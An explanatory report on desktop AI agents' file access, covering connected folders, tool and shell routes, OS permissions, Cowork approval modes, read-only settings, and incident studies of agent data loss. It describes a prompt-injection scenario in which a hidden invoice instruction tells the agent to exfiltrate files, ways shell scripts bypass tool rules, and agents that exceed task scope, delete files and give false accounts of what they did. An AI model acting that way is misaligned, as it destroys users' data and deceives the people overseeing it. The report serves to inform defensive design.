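# Folder-level file access for desktop AI agents and the missing permission levels

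## How desktop agents reach files on a computer

A desktop agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks on a user's computer by calling tools that, for example, read files or run other programs. So far, most of these agents write software. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini among the products that have reached millions of users. Agents for office work have followed, including Claude Cowork. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, as of 24 November 2026 it reads and writes only in folders that the user has connected.

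A connected folder is a local folder that the user has given an agent access to, including everything in its subfolders. The agent can usually both read and change every file inside.

### From a request to a file

Suppose a user keeps eleven PDF invoices and one Excel spreadsheet in a folder called Invoices, connects the folder to an agent, and types "summarise these invoices". The language model cannot open the files itself, because it only takes in text and produces text. As Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." The files are opened by the harness, the software around the model that carries out its tool calls and applies permission checks. Anthropic's glossary, for example, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model.

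The request then goes through a cycle:

1. The harness sends the model the user's sentence, along with a description of each available tool and the inputs it takes.
2. The model produces a tool call. This is a structured piece of text that names one tool and fills in its inputs, for instance the reading tool and the location Invoices/march.pdf.
3. The harness compares the call with its permission rules. Depending on the rules, it carries out the call, refuses it, or puts a question to the user first.
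4. If the call goes ahead, the harness requests the file from the operating system, which runs a check of its own and then supplies the contents.
5. The harness adds the contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which produces either another tool call or a final answer.

A session can run through hundreds of these rounds. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison says the basic loop takes a few dozen lines of code on top of an existing model. That minimum does not include step 3. A harness with no permission rules would still summarise the invoices, so any checking at that step is something the maker has chosen to add.

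In the checks in steps 3 and 4, the harness applies rules about the agent, while the operating system applies rules about the user on whose behalf the program runs. An instruction in the conversation is not a check, though it is often mistaken for one. If a user types "leave last year's invoices alone", the model will probably comply, but the instruction doesn't change what the harness will carry out. Anthropic's permissions page for Claude Code likewise says that instructions shape what the model attempts, while the harness enforces the rules.

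### Built-in file tools and shell commands

The eleven PDFs go through the cycle as described, but the spreadsheet does not. According to Anthropic's reference page on Claude Code's tools, as of 5 December 2026, the Read tool opens PDFs, images and plain text but returns an error for Excel files. The error message directs the model to another method, such as a shell command (a text command that runs another program) or a script that can read the format. The model might therefore write a short Python script, totals.py, and run it with the harness's shell tool.

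The agent has now reached the same folder by two routes, which differ in which program opens the file. With a built-in file tool, the harness's own code opens it. The tool call includes the file's location, so the harness can check the location against a rule before opening the file. With a shell command, the harness starts a separate process (a running program) and passes it a line of text. Here, Python opens the spreadsheet. The harness has the text "python3 totals.py" beforehand and the script's printed output afterwards, but neither necessarily shows which files the script opened, changed or removed.

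Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses and found that all of them provide both built-in tools and a shell. The built-in tools cover a fixed set of common operations, and the shell covers everything else. Some researchers even favour designs with only a shell. Claude Code uses the shell even for ordinary steps. Its Read tool does not open folders, so the model lists a folder's contents with a shell command. On macOS and Linux, the default tool set also replaces the built-in search tools with equivalent shell programs. In the invoice example, the agent would probably use the shell for its first step, finding out what is in the folder.

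The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, guidance for its staff and students updated on 31 August 2026, warns that a control on one route does not automatically cover the other. A rule that stops the Read tool from opening payroll.xlsx may do nothing about a script that opens it. Anthropic has closed part of this gap. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin give the shell command "cat", which prints a file's contents, as an example of a way around a rule on the Read tool, but Anthropic's permissions page, as of 25 November 2026, lists "cat" among the commands to which Claude Code applies such rules. According to the same page, the rules do not cover a Python script that opens files itself, such as one an agent uses to read payroll.xlsx.

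### Whose access the agent has

Both routes end with the operating system's permission check, which is much older than desktop agents. On Linux, every file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits: three for the owner, three for the group and three for everyone else. In each set, one bit permits reading the file, one writing to it and one running it as a program. When a program tries to open a file, the system compares the user account the program runs under with the file's owner. If they match, it uses the owner's bits. Otherwise, it uses the group's bits if the account belongs to the group, and the last three if it doesn't, according to the Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)*.

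When a user logs on to Windows, the system creates an access token, a record of the user's identity and privileges. Every process run on the user's behalf gets a copy, which Windows checks whenever the process tries to use a protected object, according to Microsoft's *Access tokens*. On a Mac, ordinary permissions are attached to the file and apply equally to all apps, so an app running with the user's privileges can normally open, edit and save any file the user can, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC*.

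None of these checks depends on what the program is for. The result is the same for a word processor, a backup utility and an agent that the same person started. It is also the same for the script totals.py, since a program that the harness starts normally runs under the same account. This is why a local agent can do so much by default. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* tells users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

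A user could try to turn the ordinary permissions against the agent, for example by removing their own permission to write to the invoices. That would stop a careless overwrite. It would equally stop the user's own spreadsheet program. And since a file's owner may change its permissions, an agent running as the owner could put them back with one shell command. A separate user account for the agent would make a firmer boundary. The software engineer Sophie Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, accepts that in principle but observes that in practice people do all their work under one account. (macOS and Windows also have newer permissions that attach to apps instead of users.)

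### Reading, creating, overwriting, renaming, deleting

"Access to a file" covers several different operations, and operating systems already distinguish some of them. *Interlude*, a textbook chapter on Unix files (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2021), shows that when opening a file, a program has to declare how it will use it. One setting opens the file for reading only. Others open it for writing, create it if it does not exist, or cut an existing file down to zero bytes. The program then receives a handle that permits only the operations it declared.

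Overwriting is risky because opening an existing file with that last setting erases its contents before the program has written anything new. If the program then fails, the file is left empty.

On Unix-like systems such as Linux and macOS, a folder is a kind of file that lists names and the items they refer to. Renaming or deleting a file changes this list, so the system checks the folder's permissions. According to lecture slides from the University of Minnesota, it does not check the file's own permissions before deleting it.

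| Operation | In the invoice folder | Basic permission that decides on Unix-like systems |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The contents of march.pdf go to the program, and from there to the model | Read permission on the file |
| Creating | A new file, summary.txt, appears | Write permission on the folder |
| Overwriting | New figures replace the old contents of totals.csv | Write permission on the file |
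| Renaming | march.pdf becomes 2026-03.pdf, replacing any file that already had that name | Write permission on the folder |
| Deleting | march.pdf disappears from the folder | Write permission on the folder |

An agent that can write to a folder can delete a file in it even if the file's owner has marked it read-only. The permission an agent needs to save a new summary in a folder of invoices also lets it delete all the invoices. The basic permission scheme has no setting that allows adding files but not removing them. Access control lists can provide finer control, and macOS applies them to some folders by default.

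The operations also differ in whether a user can undo their effects. A backup can restore a deleted or overwritten invoice, but it can't undo the disclosure of a password or bank statement once it has left the computer. Reading also leaves the folder unchanged, so nothing there shows the user that it happened.

### Terms for limiting access

A permission level, such as no access, read-only, or read and write, defines which operations are allowed on a file or folder. With read-only access to the Invoices folder, the agent could summarise every invoice but not change any of them.

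Least privilege is the principle that a program gets only the access its present task needs. For the invoice summary, that means reading one folder and creating one file. The principle is decades old, but it suits ordinary apps better than agents, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent has only the user's request to go on, and the next request may call for something else. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to add a comment saying the job is done to item 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be able to open that item and write in its comment box, and nothing else. Then the user asks for a summary of the same item, which requires different permissions.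 The paper treats working out the right permissions from the user's words as an unsolved research problem, partly because requests tend to leave so much unsaid.

Access beyond what a task needs increases the harm an agent can do when something goes wrong. The blast radius of an action is everything it could read, change or destroy if it were wrong or hijacked. If the user had connected the whole Documents folder to get the invoices summarised, one badly written delete command could have deleted the tax returns and family photographs too.

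Hijacking usually means prompt injection, in which the agent reads content containing hidden instructions and may follow them as if the user had given them. A supplier's invoice might contain an instruction in white type to send the contents of the folder to a web address. This can happen because, in step 5 of the cycle, the harness puts the text of the invoice into the same conversation as the user's request. In Anthropic's interface, the result of a tool call is even placed in a message of the user's type, though it is labeled as a result. A maker cannot simply train the model to disregard every instruction it finds in a file, because some should be taken into account. A note in the folder saying that all amounts exclude tax, for example, ought to affect the summary. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a useful instruction from an attack by where it came from and how far it shifts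 the task, and they judge that an instruction's origin is hard to establish in current agents.

An approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse an action before the agent carries it out. Before running the script, the harness might display "python3 totals.py", which shows the script's name but not what it will do to the files. Many actions no longer trigger a prompt. As of 23 November 2026, interactive terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code start by default in a mode where a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it classes as risky.

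A sandbox limits what a program can reach, and is enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one). If totals.py runs in a sandbox that contains only the Invoices folder and tries to open the Taxes folder next to it, the attempt fails, regardless of the command's wording. A sandbox can also cover only some of the ways an agent reaches files. Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to shell commands and the programs they start, but not to the Read tool. The University of Vermont says the most common mistake is to assume that it covers the Read tool too.

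Users typically have only a coarse choice over a folder. Connecting it commonly grants an agent all five operations on everything inside, and not connecting it grants none. Summarising invoices, for example, needs only read access and the ability to create one file. Alpert described the same difficulty for a whole laptop in September 2025, having found no good way to allow an agent everything except a password manager, a bank and a file of credentials. Intermediate levels that would help are easy to name, such as reading without changing, adding files without touching the existing ones, or editing without deleting.

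## What an agent can do once a folder is connected

Claude Cowork is a good case for examining that coarse choice because Anthropic documents it for users, security staff and administrators. Cowork fits the pattern, except that Claude has to ask before it permanently deletes a file. Most of the other controls determine where the work happens or when a prompt appears, and do not reduce what Claude may do inside the folder.

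### From choosing a folder to opening a file

In the invoice example, the user first attaches the Invoices folder to a task in the Claude Desktop app. A task can have several folders, and Claude can ask for more. Anthropic's release notes for June 2026 mention an approval card for folder access. According to the course notes *2.2 Modes and Governance*, the user has to answer folder requests even in Auto mode, where Cowork otherwise asks less often.

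A path does not always show where a file or folder really is. A symbolic link points to another place on the disk, and two dots in a path mean "the folder above". If Invoices contained a link called "old" that led to the Taxes folder, the file at Invoices/old/2024.pdf would appear to be in Invoices but would actually be in Taxes. Resolving a path means following every link and every pair of dots to find the real location. According to Anthropic's administrator page as of 22 November 2026, when an employer has limited the folders that staff may attach, Cowork compares the resolved path with the employer's list, so neither links nor dots can lead outside the permitted folders. Anthropic describes this check only for employers' lists. In its help pages for ordinary users, it says that Claude works only in connected folders but does not explain how the app treats a link inside one.

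The app then remembers the decision. In June 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug that had caused the app to ask users again in some sessions about folders they had already trusted. Scheduled tasks also keep access to their folders and can open them whenever the desktop app is running, even if nobody is at the computer. In one case, access also carries over when the deployment changes. Since 10 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Configuration changelog*, an import feature for managed computers has reconnected the folders of old Cowork sessions without asking the user.

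When Claude requests march.pdf, the app checks the request against the user's permissions before running it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* (October 2026). For sessions on the user's computer, Anthropic calls this an "application-layer" system, meaning that the app, rather than the operating system, enforces the folder limit.

The app's check keeps Claude out of folders that the user has not connected. In an ordinary connection, it does not distinguish between march.pdf and a bank letter in the same folder. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*, a page for administrators, said the agent had "full read/write access to every file the user's OS account can reach" within an attached folder. This excludes only files that the user's own account cannot open, such as a colleague's private documents.

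Some optional features reach beyond connected folders. Cowork can use local MCP servers, helper programs that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that these servers run with the same permissions as any other program the user starts. Cowork can also operate the screen, mouse and keyboard. It asks before using each app, but the checks on file tools don't apply to what it does inside the app. A user who never connected the Taxes folder could still expose it by letting Claude operate the file manager.

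### On the user's computer or in Anthropic's cloud

Cowork originally ran mostly on the user's computer. The harness opened and changed files in connected folders directly, and ran shell commands and scripts in a Linux virtual machine on the same computer. In *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*, Willison (2026) quotes Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic, explaining this design. The virtual machine contained only the data the user had added to the session, so the script totals.py could read or ruin anything in Invoices but could not reach the Taxes folder beside it.

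Rieseberg says users disliked the virtual machine's effect on disk space, battery life and speed, and disliked having work stop when they closed the laptop. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic moved new tasks on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans to its own servers and removed the setting that kept tasks on the computer, according to its *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Tasks already started on users' computers stay there until they finish. As of November 2026, Team and Enterprise plans can still run sessions locally, and Anthropic turns cloud sessions on by default for Team and off by default for Enterprise.

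In a cloud session, the invoice task takes a longer route:

1. Anthropic's servers create a temporary sandbox for the session.
2. When Claude needs the spreadsheet, the session sends a request to the desktop app on the user's computer.
3. The app checks the request against the user's permissions and sends back a copy of that one file.
4. The script runs on the copy, in the sandbox.
5. To save a result in Invoices, the session sends the app another request, and the app writes the file.

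| | Session on the computer | Session in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Anthropic's servers | Anthropic's servers |
| Harness | The user's computer | Anthropic's servers |
| Shell commands and scripts | A virtual machine on the computer | A temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Reading and writing in connected folders | Directly on the computer | Through the desktop app, on request |
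| When the user closes the laptop | Work stops | Work continues without the local files |
| Local folders within reach | Those the user has connected | Those the user has connected |

Anthropic says its servers now process any local file that Claude opens. This is a bigger change for some files than for others. The text of an invoice that Claude read had to leave the computer under the old design too, because the language model never ran there. But a script in the local virtual machine could add up a spreadsheet's columns and pass only the total to the model, whereas a cloud session fetches a copy of the whole spreadsheet. Someone with a duty to keep client records on their own machine has more reason to object to the new design than someone who only asked for summaries. When the user deletes a session, Anthropic also deletes the fetched copies, subject to its retention rules.

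The move may make the original files safer, because a faulty delete command in the cloud sandbox destroys copies. If Anthropic's description is complete, any change to the user's own files must reach the desktop app as a separate request, which the app can inspect. That would narrow the gap between file tools and shell commands, because a script could no longer alter files in Invoices unseen. Claude could still ask to replace a good file with a bad one, since writing to a connected folder is allowed.

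Connecting a folder still gives the agent the same access as before. In its safety guidance, Anthropic says that isolation limits where Claude's code runs, but not what Claude can read or do with the access a user has given it. Anthropic also warns people whose employers manage their computers that connecting a local folder now makes it reachable from a cloud session, which the employer's security software on the computer cannot monitor.

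### Network and removable drives

Anthropic's administrator page of November 2026 gives rules for network drives in sessions that use a virtual machine on a Windows computer. Only the user can attach a folder on a network drive, through the folder picker, and Anthropic calls this a security boundary. The user must first map the drive, which means giving a shared folder on another machine a letter such as Z:. Cowork does not accept a raw network address.

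After that, Claude's file tools work on the drive. Scripts can reach it only if it was already mapped and available when the sandbox started. The sandbox can keep running from one session to the next, so a drive the user maps later may stay inaccessible to scripts until the sandbox restarts. The file tools also work on a USB stick or SD card, but scripts cannot access either. On macOS, Cowork treats network drives as local folders.

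In July 2026, Anthropic still told administrators that shell commands could not reach network drives. Now that they can, users don't have to copy files back and forth. But a faulty script can also do more damage, because a shared drive usually holds other people's work, which the user's account may have permission to change.

### When Cowork asks the user

Anyone who has connected a folder can also choose an approval mode, which determines whether a person or an automated check reviews an action before it happens. The mode does not limit access, though it is easily mistaken for a limit. The choice of folders determines which files Claude can reach, and a permission level, where there is one, determines whether Claude can only read those files or also change them. Anthropic's *Permission modes* draws a similar distinction for the company's coding agent, where modes control when the agent asks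 for approval and sandboxes limit what an action can reach.

As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic describes three modes:

- In Manual, Claude pauses and the user allows or denies each request.
- In Auto, an automated check reviews actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Cowork goes back to asking at each step.
- In Skip, Claude neither pauses nor undergoes an automated check, apart from connector tools that the user has set to "Always ask".

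Auto is becoming the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, while Manual remains the usual default on Enterprise plans. Anthropic acknowledges that the automated check can miss risky actions, and suggests Manual for work with important files.

Anthropic explains the modes mainly through connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as email. For each connector tool, a user can choose among "Always allow", "Needs approval", "Always ask" and "Blocked". A user can therefore block the tool that sends email and keep the one that reads it. Anthropic describes no similar setting for a connected folder, such as one that lets Claude read the invoices freely but requires it to ask before changing them.

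In the managed deployments described below, an administrator can make Cowork ask before every use of its Write and Edit tools. But Anthropic notes in its configuration reference that shell commands can still change files without a prompt unless the administrator makes Cowork ask about those too.

Another maker, Snowflake, separates reading from writing for databases but not for files in CoCo, its agent for data work. According to Snowflake's *Permission modes*, CoCo's optional Auto mode, still in preview, lets it read and edit files in the user's workspace without a prompt. For databases, read-only queries pass as routine, and other actions go through further checks, including one by a language model.

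In every Cowork mode, even Skip, the user has to select "Allow" before Claude permanently deletes a file, as Anthropic confirmed in October 2026. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Cowork*, contains a slightly broader promise that deleting anything needs the user's approval.

Overwriting fits neither description. If Claude saves a new version of totals.csv over the old one, or empties the file by mistake, the old figures are gone even though no file has been deleted in the ordinary sense. The same happens when Claude gives a file a name that another file already has. Anthropic's help pages mention no special prompt for either case, so users can't count on one. This is a serious omission in a safeguard against data loss, because much of what people do with Cowork is edit existing documents.

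An approval can also cover more than one file. The configuration changelog for managed deployments describes a scheduled task's approval to delete files "in one of its folders". Anthropic says that since 10 November 2026, such an approval has lasted 30 days unless the administrator sets a different period. A task that runs every night could therefore delete files for a month after a single approval. The limit is still an improvement, since a scheduled task's other approvals don't expire unless the administrator sets a limit.

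### The read-only mode for administrators

In February 2026, Syracuse University kept Cowork switched off for everyone in its organisation. The university's *Claude Cowork* lists among its reasons that administrators could only turn Cowork on or off for the whole organisation, and that users might connect a folder of student records or research data without understanding how much access they were granting.

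By July, administrators could at least restrict which folders users attach. A setting called allowedWorkspaceFolders lists the permitted folders, and the permission covers everything inside them. Users can attach any folder their account can open if no list is set, and none if the list is empty.

In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's page on this setting, the list contains only locations, and every attached folder can be both read and written to. In the version of 22 November 2026, an entry can also have a mode, and "ro" makes the folder read-only. Anthropic gives the example of a company that lets staff work in their own Claude folder and consult a shared reference folder without changing it.

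The version with the read-only mode is the current one. Anthropic's configuration reference from early December 2026 includes the mode, and the changelog records adjustments to it on 8 October, 22 October and 1 December. An administrator can include a variable in a location, and each computer fills it in. Before the 22 October change, if a computer could not fill in the variable, the app ignored the read-only entry, which could leave the files open to changes under a broader entry. The app now makes the folder containing the variable read-only instead.

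How firmly the mode holds depends on which part of the Claude Desktop app is using the folder. The app also includes Code, a version of Anthropic's coding agent, and the same list applies to both:

| Where Claude is working | File tools | Shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork | Cannot change the folder | Cannot change the folder |
| Code on the user's computer | Cannot change the folder | Can change the folder |
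| Code on a remote Linux or Mac computer | Cannot change the folder | Partly limited, where a sandbox runs |
| Code on a remote Windows computer | No limit enforced | No limit enforced |

The difference probably comes from where the scripts run. Cowork in these deployments still uses a virtual machine on the user's computer, which can make a folder read-only to the scripts inside it. In Code, shell commands run on the computer itself, and path rules and optional sandboxes limit them. Anthropic advises administrators to rely on operating system permissions for folders that must not change.

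Read-only mode also doesn't keep files private, because Claude can read every folder on the list, whatever its mode. Anthropic therefore warns administrators against listing a user's whole home folder, which holds the secret keys that the user's programs use to log in to other computers. The setting has no option between its two modes, so an administrator can't let Claude add a summary to the reference folder while protecting the documents already there.

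Few people can use the mode, because it belongs to what Anthropic calls Claude Desktop on third-party. In that version, an organisation gets the language model through a provider such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, or through its own gateway. Administrators usually set the mode with the software they use to manage the organisation's computers. The standard Team and Enterprise plans have a setting with the same name, but as of October 2026 Anthropic's *Enterprise configuration for Claude Desktop* described it as a list of locations, with no modes. Enterprise customers can also fill in that list in their organisation settings.

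Ordinary Pro and Max users have no documented equivalent. A technically confident user could apparently run the app in third-party mode with their own provider account and use its in-app configuration window, but would have to give up the ordinary Claude sign-in. The app's chat feature already supports read-only access in third-party deployments, where code that analyses attached files can read, but not change, folders the user has added to a project. A Pro user who only wants the invoices summarised must still allow Claude to rewrite them when connecting the folder to Cowork.

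## How far harm can spread from one connected folder

A user who connects the Invoices folder for a summary gives Claude more access than the task needs. How bad a mistake or an attack can get depends on that surplus. The blast radius has three parts:

- the files the agent can read
- the files it can change or delete
- the channels through which data can leave, such as web requests, email, a browser, or a folder that other people can open.

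An agent can destroy only the files it can change, and it can disclose only the files it can read, if at least one channel for sending data out is open. The exception is the company that runs the language model, which receives whatever the agent reads. Anthropic similarly tells Cowork users that the impact of a failure depends almost entirely on what Claude can read and what it has permission to do.

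### Counting the exposed files

Suppose an accountant connects a folder of 10,000 files and asks for a summary of last month's invoices. The agent needs to read 40 files and create one.

| Access | Existing files it can read | Existing files it can change or delete | Where it can add files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access to the folder | 10,000 | 10,000 | Anywhere in the folder |
| Read-only access, plus one empty output folder | 10,000 | 0 | The output folder |
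| Per-file access | 40 | 0 | The one new file |

Full access lets the agent read 250 times as many files as the task requires and delete all 10,000, although the task doesn't involve changing any of them. Read-only access with an output folder protects every existing file from damage but doesn't limit disclosure. Per-file access limits possible disclosure to 40 files, which still contain customers' names and bank details. If the task were to update an existing ledger instead of creating a summary, the accountant would have to let the agent change that one file under either narrower arrangement.

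None of the three arrangements closes a channel. Network limits can, but they may have gaps. As of late October 2026, Cowork's network permissions do not cover its web search and web fetch tools or any MCP servers, according to Anthropic's safety guidance. The fetch tool is more limited than a browser because it opens only search results and addresses the user has shared.

The counts don't measure how likely harm is. They also give every file equal weight, although losing a duplicate invoice does no harm and a text file of passwords can give access to accounts unrelated to the folder. The counts can also be too low, because links and synchronisation carry changes to files outside the folder.

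### Harm in 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues made the first systematic study of how agents misuse files. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, leaving out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97), Codex (61) and Cursor (37).

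They classed 158 reports as incidents, with confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack. The remaining 83 describe weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. To label the reports, the researchers first worked through 100 by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined their definitions as they went. The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each row leaves out reports that did not contain the relevant information:

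| | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | Harmful writes 44%, deletions 39%, leaks of secrets 17% |
| Where the harm fell | Outside the project 42% (system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13%) |
| How the agent reacted | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, recognised the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When the user noticed | Immediately 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
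| Whether the user could recover | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, not fully 40% |

The 40% consists of 23% in which the user lost everything affected and 17% in which the user lost part of it.

Harmful writes, such as replacing working code with placeholders, cutting files down to zero bytes and replacing real data with invented data, outnumber deletions in the study. A safeguard that prompts the user only before deletion, as Cowork's does, therefore misses the most common kind of damage. The harm can also grow when an agent doesn't recognise its mistake, because it keeps working with the damaged files and its closing message gives the user no reason to look for a backup.

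Most of the causes were not attacks. Zhong and colleagues found a wrong action by the model in 130 of the 290 reports, and prompt injection in 21. Failures of the harness's safeguards also contributed to many of the reports. In 50 reports, the model went beyond the scope of the task. One agent that was supposed to delete only the files it had created deleted all of a project's code. Another, looking for a file in the project, searched the user's entire home folder. Small mistakes in a command can have the same effect. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a case from November 2025 in which Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named "~" and later tried to delete it. In a shell command, "~" stands for the user's home folder, so the command deleted the home folder instead.

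These percentages don't give a rate of harm, because public reports don't include the total number of sessions in which agents worked on files. The 207 cases could have come from a million sessions or a billion. People are also more likely to report that an agent wiped their drive than that it deleted one old spreadsheet, which they may never notice. Leaks are especially easy to miss because a stolen file stays where it was, but security researchers look for them, which raises their share among the exploits. The totals for each product don't show which products are safer either, because the products differ in how many people use them and where those people complain.

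Most of the reports concern coding agents, so some of the results apply less well to office work. A coding agent often has good reason to touch files outside the project, such as settings that several programs share. The 42% may therefore be too high for an agent that works only in connected folders. The study may also understate how hard recovery is in office work. Programmers usually keep their work in Git, which records successive versions of a project, and Zhong and colleagues count restoring a file from Git as easy. A folder of scanned letters usually has no such version history.

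One of the few well-known office cases involved Cowork. Soon after its launch in January 2026, the investor Nick Davidov used it to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission for temporary Office files only. According to Docker, Claude used shell commands to delete a folder with 15 years of family photographs, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. Docker sells software for isolating programs, so it has an interest in telling such stories. The case is still instructive because Claude's access extended to photographs that Davidov's permission did not cover.

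Similar accidents have happened since the study's period ended. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, which makes Codex, explained a handful of deletions by the model GPT-5.6 in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Most commonly, the model tried to point HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This mostly happened when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without its sandbox. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a similar confusion between a home folder and a temporary backup. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user on OpenAI's forum reported losing about 240 GB from a Downloads folder and other places after asking Codex to move source code to the same drive.

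### Links that lead out of the folder

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* traces the story to a Reddit post that is no longer online. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

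The project was software for analysing historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The developer asked the agent to refresh a mirror, or second copy, of the project. An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions.

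A junction is a Windows link that works much like a symbolic link but leads only to folders. The folder can be on a different disk in the same computer, as Microsoft's *Hard links and junctions* explains. If Invoices contained a junction to D:\Taxes, a script that emptied Invoices without checking for junctions would treat the link as an ordinary folder and delete the tax returns, even though no command mentioned D:\Taxes. A safe script checks each folder and, if it is a junction, removes the link without following it.

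By the developer's analysis, the agent's script instead left the junctions in place and deleted the live project files they led to. The log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 were in the old mirror, so about 87% of the deleted files were ones the developer wanted to keep. The script also damaged the folder where Git stores the project's history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another server. The agent recognised the harm, but the script had already finished when the agent wrote, in Antipov's Russian rendering, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something".

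A boundary around the mirror could have helped if the operating system had applied it to each junction's target. Drawing the boundary around the whole project probably would not have helped, because the agent also had a legitimate reason to work on the live files.

Human programmers make the same mistake. Microsoft's *RedirectionGuard* (2025) describes a Windows service that regularly empties its own temporary folder. If an attacker replaces that folder with a junction to the Windows system folder, the service deletes system files. In 2024, Microsoft disclosed 42 security flaws in which a program followed a path to the wrong place, and 32 of them relied on attacker-created junctions. Microsoft warns developers in *Reparse Points and File Operations* that they need to understand such links to write reliable programs. An agent that writes a new clean-up script for each task has to handle these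 links correctly every time, usually without the testing that a Windows service gets.

Programs must opt in to RedirectionGuard, the protection Microsoft built in response, so it would not have saved the developer's files unless the script had turned it on. It blocks only junctions created by users without administrator rights. Microsoft designed it for services with more privileges than the attacker, whereas an agent's script normally has the same privileges as the user. Microsoft considered letting people create junctions only to folders they can write to, but decided this would break too many legitimate uses. That restriction does apply to programs inside a Windows sandbox.

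A hard link is a second name for the same file on the same disk. If a file in Taxes also has a name in Invoices, deleting the Invoices name leaves the file in Taxes intact, but overwriting the file changes it under both names. Resolving the path does not reveal the link, because both names are real paths and neither points to the other. Unlike junctions, hard links cannot point to folders, so each one adds only one file to the count.

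### Synchronised folders and colleagues' copies

A folder can also extend to other people's computers. Microsoft's OneDrive and SharePoint store files on Microsoft's servers and keep copies on users' machines, with OneDrive mostly holding one person's files and SharePoint a team's. If Invoices belongs to a SharePoint library that a team synchronises, a deletion by one person's agent spreads as follows:

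1. The agent deletes march.pdf from the copy of the folder on the user's computer.
2. The synchronisation program on that computer moves the server's copy to the library's online recycle bin.
3. The same program on each colleague's computer removes the colleague's copy.

Until spring 2026, step 3 put the file in the colleague's own recycle bin, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *OneDrive Sync Client Changes How It Processes Deleted Files* (2026). Microsoft's *MC1269861* (2026), a notice to administrators, announced that from May the program would remove such files directly from the disk. Administrators cannot turn the change off. Microsoft wanted faster synchronisation and a single place from which to restore files, but the change also eliminates the spare copies that colleagues' computers happened to keep in their recycle bins.

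Files deleted in the ordinary way still go to the recycle bin on the computer where the deletion happened. But many shell commands bypass it, so a file that an agent's script deletes may survive only online.

The security company Heimdal published a hypothetical scenario from its system administrator Alex Panait, who had tested Cowork for several weeks. An employee who has synchronised the whole marketing library connects the folder and types "Clean up my documents." Claude might then rename, rewrite or delete files it identifies as unnecessary, and the changes would reach the whole organisation. Cowork's deletion prompt would interrupt the deletions, but not the renaming or rewriting.

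Microsoft's support pages describe several ways to recover:

| Remedy | What it reverses | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Online recycle bin | Deletions | 30 days for personal accounts; normally 93 days for work and school accounts |
| Version history | Changes to one file | The library must have version history switched on |
| Restoring a whole OneDrive | All changes | Last 30 days; Microsoft 365 subscribers only |
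| Restoring a shared library | All changes by everyone | Last 30 days; site owners only; version history switched on |

The recycle bin and version history are usually enough to restore a few files. If an agent has rewritten thousands, restoring them one at a time is impractical, and the remaining option is to return the whole library to an earlier state. According to Microsoft's *Restore a shared library*, this undoes every change made to its files and folders after the chosen moment. That would include any work colleagues had done since the agent's mistake, which the team would have to recover separately. Only a site owner can start the restoration, according to the University System of New Hampshire's *SharePoint/Teams*, so the person whose agent caused the damage may have to ask someone else to do it.

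The same is true of folders that one person shares from OneDrive. Microsoft's *Restore deleted files or folders in OneDrive* explains that deleted contents go to the owner's recycle bin, even if someone else deleted them. The owner can restore them, but the person who deleted them cannot.

Harm is also harder to undo when it is discovered late. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, 10% of users noticed the harm only later, and a user who discovers after six weeks that an agent has garbled a set of figures can no longer restore the whole library to the day before the damage. A mass deletion can also fill the recycle bin, and for personal accounts, Microsoft's *What happens when you delete files in the cloud* warns that a full bin automatically loses its oldest items. Once a file has been permanently removed from the OneDrive bin, Microsoft's *Restore your OneDrive* says it "can never be recovered."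 For SharePoint, an older Microsoft support page says that the company keeps backups for 14 days after the actual deletion and that administrators can ask its support staff for help.

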